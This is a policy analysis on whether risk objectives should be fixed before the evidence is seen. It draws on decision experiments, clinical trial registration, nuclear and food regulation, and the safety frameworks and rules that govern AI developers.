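These experiments don't show whether someone who ticks an objective on a master list had cared about it all along and forgotten it, or started to care about it when she read it. Bond and colleagues allow for both, since they describe listing objectives as partly recalling them and partly constructing them from more general knowledge. If people mostly forget their objectives, better prompts will allow a board to state them early. But if people mostly construct objectives as they go, a board that commits early may commit to views it hasn't properly formed.

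One result from Bond and colleagues suggests that making a decision does not add much to people's lists of objectives. Of the 295 students, 141 had already chosen an internship and 154 had not. The first group listed 6.2 objectives on average and the second 6.6, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If people discovered many new objectives by deciding, the students who had already chosen should have listed more. However, the researchers compared the length of the lists, so the decision may still have changed which objectives were on them or how much each one mattered.

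The music-dictionary experiment described earlier is better evidence that people construct their preferences, because how they valued the dictionaries depended on whether they could compare the two, and nobody had forgotten anything. A buyer who committed after seeing one dictionary at a time would have been stuck with a preference she might have dropped once she could compare them.

Uhlmann and Cohen's participants also constructed their criteria during the choice, but those criteria depended on the applicant's sex, which should have been irrelevant. The dictionary buyers, by contrast, learned something useful from a comparison. A board that revises its objectives after seeing an evaluation could be responding to useful information or to something that should be irrelevant. This favours the compromise of practising on invented results, because the directors would not yet know which answer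 would let them release their own model.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Medical researchers have tried prior commitment on a much larger scale. A clinical trial usually measures many things, and researchers who choose the main one afterwards can pick whichever looks best. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one shows a benefit is 1 − 0.975<sup>20</sup>, or about 40%. Real outcomes tend to be related, which lowers the figure but doesn't remove the problem. A public registry addresses it by having researchers name in advance their *primary outcome*, the result by which readers should judge the trial.

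*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

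In 12 of the 25 later trials, some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome showed a significant benefit. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of these trials could have reported a success, which is not far from the rate among the earlier trials.

But this is a comparison of two periods, not an experiment, and other things changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin reject several rival explanations. Researchers compared treatments with a placebo about as often in both periods, so the later drugs were not tested against noticeably tougher alternatives. Drug companies gave money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, but one would expect their influence to produce more positive results, not fewer. Researchers had not obviously run out of promising drugs either, since US regulators had approved all of the treatments.

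Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, and Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain some of the trend. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

The kind of outcome changed as well. Earlier trials often used intermediate measures such as blood pressure or scans of the arteries, which may be easier to improve than survival. Sorting the trials roughly by primary outcome gives the following:

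| Primary outcome | Benefit, published before 2000 | Benefit, published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, heart attack, stroke or a similar event | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| An intermediate measure | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
| All trials | 17 of 30 | 2 of 25 |

The fall is still there among trials that counted deaths and other events, so the change in outcomes can't explain all of it.

Trial size might explain some of the rest. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (Kastrati, Raeisi-Dehkordi and colleagues, 2024) examined 82 trials with more than 10,000 participants each and found that few had significant results. Smaller trials published before them had given more favourable results. If the later heart trials were bigger, they may have corrected overestimates from earlier research, whether or not anyone had registered them.

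The timing also casts some doubt on the idea that registration caused the fall. Kaplan and Irvin count a trial as registered if it was registered any time before publication, which could be years after the first data came in. By the start dates they give, 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, and 12 began before the 1997 law that led to the registry. The researchers on those 12 trials could not have registered their outcomes there when the trials began, though they may have fixed them in private plans. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't establish cause and effect from their data.

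### Late registration and switched outcomes

Studies in other areas of medicine have had mixed results. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports favourable results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%), compared with 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). This gap is weaker support for registration than it appears, because the rate varied only slightly with when trials were registered. It was 64% for trials registered before anyone had measured the primary outcome and, calculating from the published figures, 69% (42 of 61) for those registered later. Most of the gap is therefore between trials with a registration and trials without one, and researchers who never register may be less careful in other ways too.

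*Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* found that registered and unregistered acupuncture trials had significant primary results at similar rates (53% and 56%). The rate was slightly higher for trials registered in advance than for the rest (58% against 51%). This is the opposite of what one would expect if registration had stopped researchers from selecting favorable outcomes, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

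Registration may have little effect because researchers can get around it. In *outcome switching*, they register one primary outcome and report another. Readers can discover the switch if somebody compares the registration with the published paper, but many trials were not registered in advance. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covers 362 trials published in digestive and liver disease journals between 2017 and 2021. Researchers had registered 249 of them (69%) in advance, and that share did not rise noticeably over the five years.

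This happened even though medical journals can refuse to publish. An international committee of journal editors made advance registration a condition of publication in 2005, but many trials still went unregistered or were registered late, according to *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016). An AI company that publishes its criteria on its own website needs no journal's approval. It also releases only a few models a year and changes its tests between them, so outsiders can't look for a pattern across 55 similar cases the way Kaplan and Irvin did.

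### Registering a safety evaluation

Before testing begins, an AI developer could similarly register its tests, its scoring rules and the result that would count as dangerous. In medicine, a single primary outcome makes it harder for drug researchers, who usually hope to find an effect, to claim one by luck. But a developer that wants to release its model usually hopes to find no dangerous effect, so copying this rule directly would let it ignore warning signs in its other results.

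In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, the main measure showed no sign that AI helped novices. The estimate that AI probably did help came from an analysis the researchers had not planned. Readers would be right to distrust such a result in a drug trial, but in a safety evaluation it may be a good reason to keep testing.

A developer could deal with this by letting only tests it had named in advance support a claim that the model is safe, while letting any result, planned or not, trigger further investigation. This would produce false alarms. With 20 unrelated tests, a harmless model would have a 40% chance of looking dangerous on at least one, the same chance the useless drug had of looking beneficial. The developer could repeat the worrying test, now named in advance, on fresh participants or tasks, though this would cause a delay.

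## The record of nuclear, environmental and food regulators

The experiments on prior commitment lasted weeks at most, but nuclear, environmental and food regulators have argued for decades about how to state acceptable risk and who should state it. Their history therefore shows what happens to such statements when new evidence arrives and officials change.

### The US nuclear safety goals

US law has required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear plants since 1954, but Congress left regulators to define the term. For two decades they relied on engineering rules, such as requiring several independent barriers against a leak, and did not calculate how much risk remained. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that nobody had a method for calculating it until the Reactor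 Safety Study of 1975.

The goals came after those estimates. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and a presidential commission told the NRC to explain more clearly how safe reactors should be. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed trial goals in 1980. The NRC issued drafts in 1982 and 1983 and adopted a final policy in August 1986.

The people who wrote the goals therefore had 11 years of risk estimates. During a two-year trial of the 1983 draft, NRC staff also compared it with some of the agency's past decisions and found that the draft mostly agreed with them. This was a sensible way to catch a badly drafted goal, but it also made the final goals more likely to match what the NRC was already doing. The case is weak evidence for the benefits of committing in advance, at least for the reactors that existed in 1986.

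It is a better example of stating objectives separately from the evidence. The advisory committee described setting the criteria as a mainly social and political task, and treated estimating the risk as a technical one. Its 1980 proposal was unusually explicit about values, suggesting spending up to $1 million to prevent a later death from cancer and $5 million to prevent an early death. It gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths in one accident would count as about 4,000. The final policy included neither the spending limits nor the extra weight.

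The 1986 policy starts with two risk objectives in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual. The risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. Two health objectives then put a number on "significant":

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
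- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Many industry commenters had wanted 1%. The 1983 draft averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. Using 10 miles makes the objective stricter because it leaves out many people too far away to receive much radiation. Both versions limit the average risk per person, so a plant near a city can meet the objective as easily as one in the countryside, even though an accident near the city could kill many more people.

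### From health objectives to reactor damage

The health risk from an accident depends on factors such as the weather and the evacuation, so it is difficult to calculate for every plant. Regulators therefore use two indicators of what happens at the reactor instead: how often its core would suffer severe damage, and how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape before people nearby could leave.

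| Measure | Limit per year | Stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Early death, within 1 mile | 1 in 2 million | – |
| Fatal cancer, within 10 miles | 1 in 500,000 | – |
| Core damage, per reactor | 1 in 10,000 | Fatal cancer |
| Large early release, per reactor | 1 in 100,000 | Early death |

The first two figures come from a 2019 industry guide that the NRC endorsed. They imply a background risk of about 5 in 10,000 for fatal accidents and 2 in 1,000 for fatal cancer. If core damage happens once in 10,000 years, a plant meets the cancer objective as long as the average person within 10 miles has at most a 1 in 50 chance of dying from cancer as a result (0.000002 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.02).

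The core-damage figure was chosen before it became a benchmark for meeting the health objectives, although EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, describes both indicators as derived from those objectives with some margin. The advisory committee proposed 1 in 10,000 as a goal for large-scale fuel melting in 1980, and the NRC put a similar limit beside the health objectives in its 1982 draft. The NRC left the figure out of the 1986 policy and brought it back in 1990 as a "subsidiary benchmark". Calculations may well show that it satisfies the health objectives.

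Another attempt to link the levels failed. In its 1986 policy, the NRC suggested that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it didn't define "large". NRC staff worked on a definition for years and concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the rule several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The NRC then let them stop. An indicator can thus become a much stricter policy even if nobody has decided that the public needs more protection.

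### What the goals do in law

According to an NRC policy paper, the 1986 statement was not a regulation. The NRC presumes that a plant that complies with its detailed rules gives adequate protection, and it does not grant or refuse a licence based on the safety goals alone. The advisory committee wanted staff to use the goals to judge whether the rules were strict enough for reactors as a group. In 1990 the NRC agreed, saying that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

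The goals still affect individual plants. Under guidance from the late 1990s, an owner whose reactor exceeds the core-damage figure should propose only changes that lower the risk or leave it the same. The goals also help determine when the NRC can order improvements beyond adequate protection, because it must show that the improvements would make a plant substantially safer and are worth the cost. A reduction in core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 or more clearly counts as substantial. A plant with a low estimated risk has less to reduce, so the same figure can make it harder for the NRC to order improvements there than at a more dangerous plant.

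Much then depends on the estimates. Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group critical of the industry, compares Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. An accident at Watts Bar was originally calculated to be about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah, but later calculations reduced this to twice as likely. If Sequoyah's figure were 1 in 100,000, recalculation would have moved Watts Bar from above the core-damage benchmark to well below it. The correction may have been right, but an outsider would need to examine the calculations to know.

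The NRC found in 1990 that a sample of plants did better than the health objectives required, and said this might or might not mean that its rules were too strict. When the industry set a target of 1 in 100,000 for core damage in new designs, the NRC praised the target but declined to require it. The NRC did not tighten its goals as reactors improved, or loosen them to save the industry money.

The NRC also did not expand the health objectives when people noticed a gap. The objectives cover deaths but not the loss of land, although the 1986 Chernobyl disaster made large areas of farmland and whole towns unusable. NRC staff raised the omission in 1997 and again in 2000, when they suggested adding a general statement about the environment, but the NRC decided not to revise the policy. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it considered the question again and chose only to update its guidance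 on costs and benefits. There were arguments for caution, including poor tools for predicting contamination, but a written objective can make it easier to neglect whatever it leaves out.

In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, optional rules for licensing new kinds of reactor. The rules keep some fixed limits, including a maximum dose of 25 rem at the edge of the site over two hours in the accidents that a plant's design must withstand (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). For other accidents, applicants propose their own overall risk measures and target levels, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. This makes sense for designs that have no conventional core to melt, but it also means that the public's protection depends on how firmly the NRC challenges what applicants propose.

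### The UK's two limits

British regulators set two risk thresholds. Under the current nuclear rules, as Koessler and colleagues describe them, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, an operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which allows it to consider cost. The US advisory committee proposed a similar pair of numbers for each risk in 1980, but the NRC did not adopt that structure.

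The UK limits also followed an argument about a particular reactor, the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) traces the limits to the public inquiry into the station. In 1979, inspectors had published principles for assessing reactors, but Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, found that these differed from the electricity company's criteria. He recommended that HSE publish its thinking on risk for discussion. HSE did so in 1988, a year after the government approved Sizewell B, and revised the paper in 1992.

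The Independent's *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'* reports that HSE wanted the risk from new stations to stay below 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the maximum for existing ones. A stricter limit for new designs makes sense because building safety in costs less than adding it later. HSE also said that it could not estimate the risk from older stations. The limit for those stations still gave inspectors a target, but nobody could show that the stations met it.

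The British approach has lasted. According to an HSE paper, regulators increasingly applied it to other major industrial risks, though not always with the same numbers. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still treats the tolerability of risk as central to its decisions. The approach may have lasted partly because its wide middle range leaves room for judgement. A reactor's estimated risk can rise from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 20,000 without crossing either limit, so an unwelcome estimate gives the regulator a reason to ask for improvements without forcing it to choose between closing the plant and changing the rule.

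The US may be moving away from that kind of duty. *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) reports that the NRC has proposed dropping the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" while leaving the specific exposure limits unchanged. If the NRC adopts the proposal, an operator that is under the limit will have less reason to reduce exposure further, and the exact level of the limit will matter more.

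### Three US reports on assessment and decisions

In the early 1980s, US agencies that regulated chemicals were assessing the same suspected carcinogens in different ways, and critics accused them of adjusting the science to suit the regulation they wanted. Some proposed that a single body carry out the assessments for every agency. Congress asked for advice, and the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, responded with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983).

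This is the report people cite for separating risk assessment from risk management. Its committee wanted agencies to keep the two distinct in their thinking and their documents, but advised against assigning them to separate organisations. It thought the main difficulty was how little anyone knew about the chemicals, and that a new organisation would not have known more.

The committee also recognised that scientists couldn't complete an assessment without making assumptions, and it identified about 50 points at which they had to choose between plausible ones. Suppose a high dose of a chemical gives tumours to 10% of rats, and people receive one ten-thousandth of that dose. The rat study is compatible with three different assumptions about how the risk changes with the dose. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, it is 0.1 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. If it falls with the square of the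 dose, it is 1 in a billion. If small doses have no effect, it is zero.

An agency that always assumes proportionality chooses to risk false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers. The committee acknowledged that this choice was not purely scientific. It recommended that agencies write down their standard assumptions, or *defaults*, before they assessed individual chemicals. Doing so commits an agency in advance to a method, but not to an acceptable level of risk. The defaults stop staff from picking the curve that suits a particular manufacturer, but they leave a policy choice inside the assessment, where the official who makes the final decision may not notice it.

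By the 1990s, agencies were also producing careful assessments that failed to settle disputes because the assessors had not asked what affected people wanted to know. For example, an agency might calculate that a waste incinerator adds a cancer risk of 1 in a million, while its neighbours are worried about asthma and the two factories already in the area. A more precise cancer estimate would not address those concerns. The Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) recommended combining analysis with deliberation throughout, so that officials, scientists and affected people discuss which harms to study as well as what the results mean.

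Engineers still make a similar argument. Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026), in *Beyond the Triplet*, point out that a chemical store could explode, pollute groundwater, slowly expose its neighbours to chemicals or set off failures at nearby sites. They call risk assessment political because someone has to choose which of these dangers to analyse, but this shows only that the choice of question is political.

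The third report, *Science and Decisions* (2009), dealt with delays in risk assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency had been assessing trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, since the 1980s and had still not finished. Assessments had become longer and more complicated, but not necessarily more useful to the people waiting for them. The committee recommended a planning stage in which decision-makers, assessors and affected groups agree on the problem, the options and the level of detail they need. Assessors would then compare the options, which might take less work than determining a chemical's exact risk.

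This is close to the order of steps in structured decision-making. The committee kept the distinction between assessment and management. It thought managers should help decide what the assessors study, but wanted safeguards to stop managers from influencing the results.

The 2009 committee also pointed out unwritten defaults. When an agency had no data on a chemical, it often left the chemical out of the calculation, which in effect gave it a risk of zero. This is the opposite of the caution in the usual cancer assumptions, and it rewards manufacturers for not testing. An AI developer does something similar if it adds up the dangers it has evaluated and counts the others as zero.

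The three committees based their advice on experience and argument. None of them tested its preferred order against another, so their reports can't show that early planning leads to better decisions. People who had worked with separation for 26 years still kept the distinction, but they involved decision-makers earlier.

### EU food law and glyphosate

The EU went further and gave risk assessment to a separate organisation, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). A 2002 law set it up after the "mad cow" crisis of the 1990s damaged trust in official advice. The European Commission and the member states make the decisions. Under the law, they must take account of EFSA's opinions and other legitimate factors, and they may take precautionary measures when the science is uncertain.

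The renewal of glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, shows where this line falls. EU approval was due to expire in December 2023. That July, EFSA's *Glyphosate* reported no "critical areas of concern". EFSA calls a concern critical when it affects every proposed use of a substance and so prevents approval.

The phrase therefore has a narrow legal meaning. Using cautious assumptions, EFSA found a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed uses. This did not count as critical because 11 uses remained, and even a high risk in 22 uses would not have counted. The rule comes from EU pesticide law, which allows a substance to be approved if at least one representative use is safe and leaves the other uses to later restrictions. Legislators made that value judgement years earlier, and EFSA applied it.

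Both critics and producers of glyphosate read more into EFSA's wording than it meant. HEAL, a health campaign group, criticised EFSA for concluding that glyphosate "does not pose unacceptable risks" to health, although the Commission and governments were responsible for deciding what was acceptable. *Glyphosate renewal* (Cozier, 2023) quotes the producers welcoming "final scientific conclusions", although EFSA had been unable to finish assessing the risk to consumers from their diet, the risk to aquatic plants and one of the impurities in glyphosate.

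Separation did not end the scientific dispute either. Blenkinsop (2023) recalls in *EU agency sees no major reason to block glyphosate* that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had called glyphosate probably carcinogenic in 2015. The EU's chemicals agency found in 2022 that it did not meet the criteria for a carcinogen. The two agencies drew on different sets of studies and weighed them differently, which no rule about who makes the final decision could have prevented. People often attribute the dispute to a difference in scope, because the cancer agency looks at hazard, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while EFSA also considers how much of it people encounter. That does not explain the chemicals agency's finding, since it ignores exposure too, as BfR, Germany's risk assessment institute, notes.

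The biodiversity part of EFSA's conclusion matters most for the argument about stating objectives first. EFSA could not reach a firm conclusion there, partly because the risks were complex and the methods were not standardised, but also because there were no agreed goals for what to protect. An assessor can estimate how many wild flowers disappear from the edge of a sprayed field, and how many insects disappear with them. Whether that loss counts as harm depends on whether the aim is to protect each field, the wider landscape or only the survival of a species. Nobody with the authority to set that aim had done so, and the scientists declined to set it themselves.

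The decision then went to the politicians, and the Commission proposed renewing approval for 10 years. In October and November, member states failed to reach a qualified majority for or against, which takes at least 55% of the states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission therefore decided alone and renewed approval until December 2033, with conditions that included a ban on using glyphosate to dry crops before harvest. EFSA's finding had removed one legal obstacle, but it did not settle how long the approval should last or whether the missing data were tolerable in the meantime.

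### How far the comparison holds for AI

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together AI developers, people from the nuclear and aviation industries, and other experts. According to the OECD's account, the discussion raised the usual doubts about copying those industries' numerical limits, because AI is new and changing, has many uses, and offers few past incidents to learn from. Some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

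The nuclear record partly supports them. The NRC admitted in its 1986 policy that experience of severe accidents was lacking. But nuclear engineers could estimate the risk of an accident from the reactor's parts. They knew roughly how often pumps and valves failed, and could use physics to work out what would happen if several failed together. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for an AI model whose abilities appear during training. The nuclear estimates also stayed relevant for longer, because a reactor runs for decades. The NRC's trial of its draft goals took two years, and in that time an AI developer would have released several new models.

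A more basic difference between nuclear power and AI is the role of deliberate attacks. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks, but misuse by criminals and terrorists is one of AI developers' main worries. Nuclear regulation is more a warning than an example to follow here, because regulators set numerical goals only for the risks they could calculate.

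The nuclear numbers would also allow far more expected deaths if applied to AI, because an AI model could endanger a whole country. If 1,000 people live within a mile of a reactor, a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million each comes to one expected death every 2,000 years. For about 340 million Americans, the same individual risk comes to 170 expected deaths a year, equivalent to a yearly chance of about 1 in 6,000 that a million people die. A limit per person that seems very strict around a power station could be far too loose for AI, so a developer would also need a limit on the size of a disaster, much as the advisory committee wanted in 1980.

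Participants at the summit warned against applying one standard to every danger, because cybercrime is well established while the risk of AI acting on its own is much more speculative. They also thought that numerical limits can hide the value judgements behind them. Both points fit the regulators' earlier experience. HSE had no estimate for old reactors to compare with its limit, and EFSA had no agreed biodiversity goal against which to judge its estimates.

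The NRC's indirect use of its goals seems the easiest part of its approach to apply to AI. Koessler and colleagues describe US nuclear regulation as an exception among industries because the regulators use risk thresholds to work out which safety measures to require, instead of comparing each decision with the limit. An AI regulator could likewise ask whether companies' capability thresholds and safeguards, taken together, would keep the risk below a stated level. If it did this on a fixed schedule, a company with a product to launch would find the answer harder to influence.

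## What AI developers' frameworks and AI laws state in advance

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable. Each company was free to choose its own thresholds, whereas nuclear regulators set such limits for the companies they supervised. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time Stelling, Murray and colleagues examined them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Six others that had made the promise, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not yet published one, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had never made the promise.

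The EU and California have since built rules around these frameworks. A law that requires a company to follow its own framework can only be as strict as the framework, so the wording matters more than it did when following it was voluntary.

### An audit of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues wrote their audit at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, taken from a proposal that adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation to AI. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention it, 25% if it addressed it partially, 50% if it did so moderately, and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Saying that the company "may" do something scored lower than saying that it "will". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, two more checked the scores for consistency, and the audit includes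 a reason for each of the 780 scores.

The table shows some of the results, in per cent. G42 is a technology company based in the United Arab Emirates.

| Developer | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
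| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| Median of all twelve | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Best score on every criterion | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 | 54 |

The lowest overall score was 8%, for Cohere. Each overall score is the average of the four columns to its left, and the ranking depends on that equal weighting. Someone who cared only about identifying and analysing risks would rank OpenAI first (30%), Meta second (25%) and Anthropic third.

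The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best framework for each criterion. It would score well on governance but badly on risk analysis, which includes stating how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow board committees and auditors from banks, but that methods for defining and measuring an acceptable level of AI risk may not exist yet.

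The scores rate documents, so a company with careful practices but a short framework would score badly. A company can also score well and then ignore what it wrote. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. The audit checks only whether a commitment is present, so a capability threshold set far too high could still earn full marks. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta only 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, because it covers a wider range of evidence.

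The low scores partly reflect the standard that Stelling and colleagues chose, which they call aspirational. A company that thinks nobody can honestly quantify AI risk will lose marks for saying so. The quotations the researchers collected are therefore more informative than the percentages.

### Severity without probability

As an example of a complete statement of acceptable risk, Stelling and colleagues give a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. No framework contains a comparable statement. Meta scored highest on defining its risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the other companies scored below 10%.

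Several frameworks say what kind of harm they are meant to prevent. Meta lists catastrophic outcomes, including widespread economic damage from long-running fraud and scams. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI defines severe harm as at least thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its financial threshold is more than 100 times xAI's. Google DeepMind mentions a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened" nor "severe".

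These statements help show roughly what each company is trying to protect, but none of them is a risk threshold, because none gives a probability. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, is compatible with very different levels of risk. If a disaster would kill 5,000 people, a company that accepted a 1-in-100 chance of it each year would be accepting 50 expected deaths a year, while one that accepted a one-in-a-million chance would be accepting 0.005.

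The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how the Forum's members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, decide in two steps whether to release a model or train it further. They first check whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, they ask whether the model is safe enough with safeguards in place.

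Companies often define the capability threshold in some detail. For instance, one way a model can reach OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. The standard for release is much less specific. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon's must "appropriately mitigate" it and Microsoft's must "effectively reduce" it. Stelling and colleagues found no framework with a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick the model may succeed. An outsider could therefore predict from a test result that a company will add safeguards, but not whether it will release the model.

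The frameworks are clearer about who decides. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for their decision procedures, and six of those scored 75%. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". Naming a decision-maker is useful, but it still lets developers choose the acceptable level of risk after they see the evidence, which a limit set in advance is meant to prevent. Hardly any framework describes asking outsiders or the public what that level should be.

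### Limits that move with competitors

The baselines that companies use to measure added risk can include other companies' models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's report, Microsoft compares a new model with the tools and information currently available, including models that anyone can download. Meta asks whether a model enables something that no existing tool does, and it counts other advanced models as existing tools. Anthropic used a fixed baseline from 2023 when it first assessed a model's risk.

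The report acknowledges that a changing baseline can lead to "risk creep". Suppose each company may add up to 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, measured against the models already on sale. Five releases that add 0.4 points each would all pass, and the total would rise by 2 points. With a fixed baseline, the second release would have failed because it would have brought the total increase to 0.8 points.

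Some frameworks also let a developer relax its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor. In mid-2025, OpenAI's framework allowed this if the company confirmed that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully, announced the change, and kept its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause, under which the company would also press for government action.

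The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the competitor constrains any one company, but it constrains an industry less. If one developer drops a safeguard, a second may lower its own to slightly above that level, and a third may then lower its own to slightly above the second's. The second and third are each more careful than the company they reacted to, but all three are less careful than before. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the company can estimate that risk.

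### Thresholds that became vaguer

Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working on the audit. The researchers could therefore compare versions.

In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework that committed it to having outside experts test its safeguards. The final version, published in August, says only that xAI "may" give qualified outsiders fuller versions of its publications. The draft also said that xAI would immediately notify law enforcement in certain cases, but the final version says that it may do so.

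The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version omits. In July, between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. The draft was not a binding promise, and the timing doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had crossed them, but outsiders would see the same sequence of events if that were the reason.

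Google DeepMind's framework has changed less. Version 2.0 set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 refers to "historical rates" and gives no figure. It also merges two cyber thresholds into one and replaces the names of the internal councils that review decisions with an "appropriate governance function".

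Stelling and colleagues also say that version 3.0, unlike version 2.0, lets the developer justify releasing a model because it adds little risk relative to competitors' models. The change may be smaller than this suggests, because the Frontier Model Forum quotes version 2.0 as already allowing weaker security for a model no more capable than other widely available ones, provided those other models had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks.

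Two companies are too few to show an industry trend, and a company may simplify its public text without weakening its internal practice. The more general problem is that neither company clearly explained its changes, so readers can't tell whether they had learned something or were making their commitments easier to meet. Companies can publish their reasons, as Anthropic did at length when it loosened its own policy in 2026.

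### The EU code and California's law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one voluntary way to comply. Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote two of the papers discussed earlier, were vice-chairs of the groups that drafted the code, so it is likely to agree with those papers in some places.

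Commitment 4 of the code, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, follows the same basic order as ISO's standard. A company specifies its criteria for accepting systemic risk, determines whether its model's risks are acceptable, and decides on that basis whether to go ahead. In its framework, the company must also justify the criteria, including their risk tiers. This would be a substantial change, since most companies have never explained why they chose their limits. CSET considers the chapter's overall standard for risk management far beyond current industry practice.

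But the code lets the company choose the level and doesn't require a number. Ziosi and colleagues point out that it allows estimates of risk in words, such as "moderate", as well as ranges of probability and financial damage. A company must say whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to proceed, but it could answer that they don't.

The code requires companies to include a safety margin in case evaluators failed to draw out a model's full abilities, the model improves after testing, or someone gets around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' existing thresholds often lack one.

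The timing rules don't ensure that a company's first framework comes before its evaluation findings. The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the European Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. By then it may have been testing the model for months, since under the code, companies are expected to run lighter evaluations throughout development. For later models, a framework will normally already be in place, although the company could revise it first.

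Each revision needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. These requirements would have addressed much of the complaint about xAI and Google DeepMind. But the rules on updates set no waiting period. A company that loosened a risk tier 15 days before a launch and gave a reason would seem to comply, unless the EU's AI Office thought the framework was no longer state of the art.

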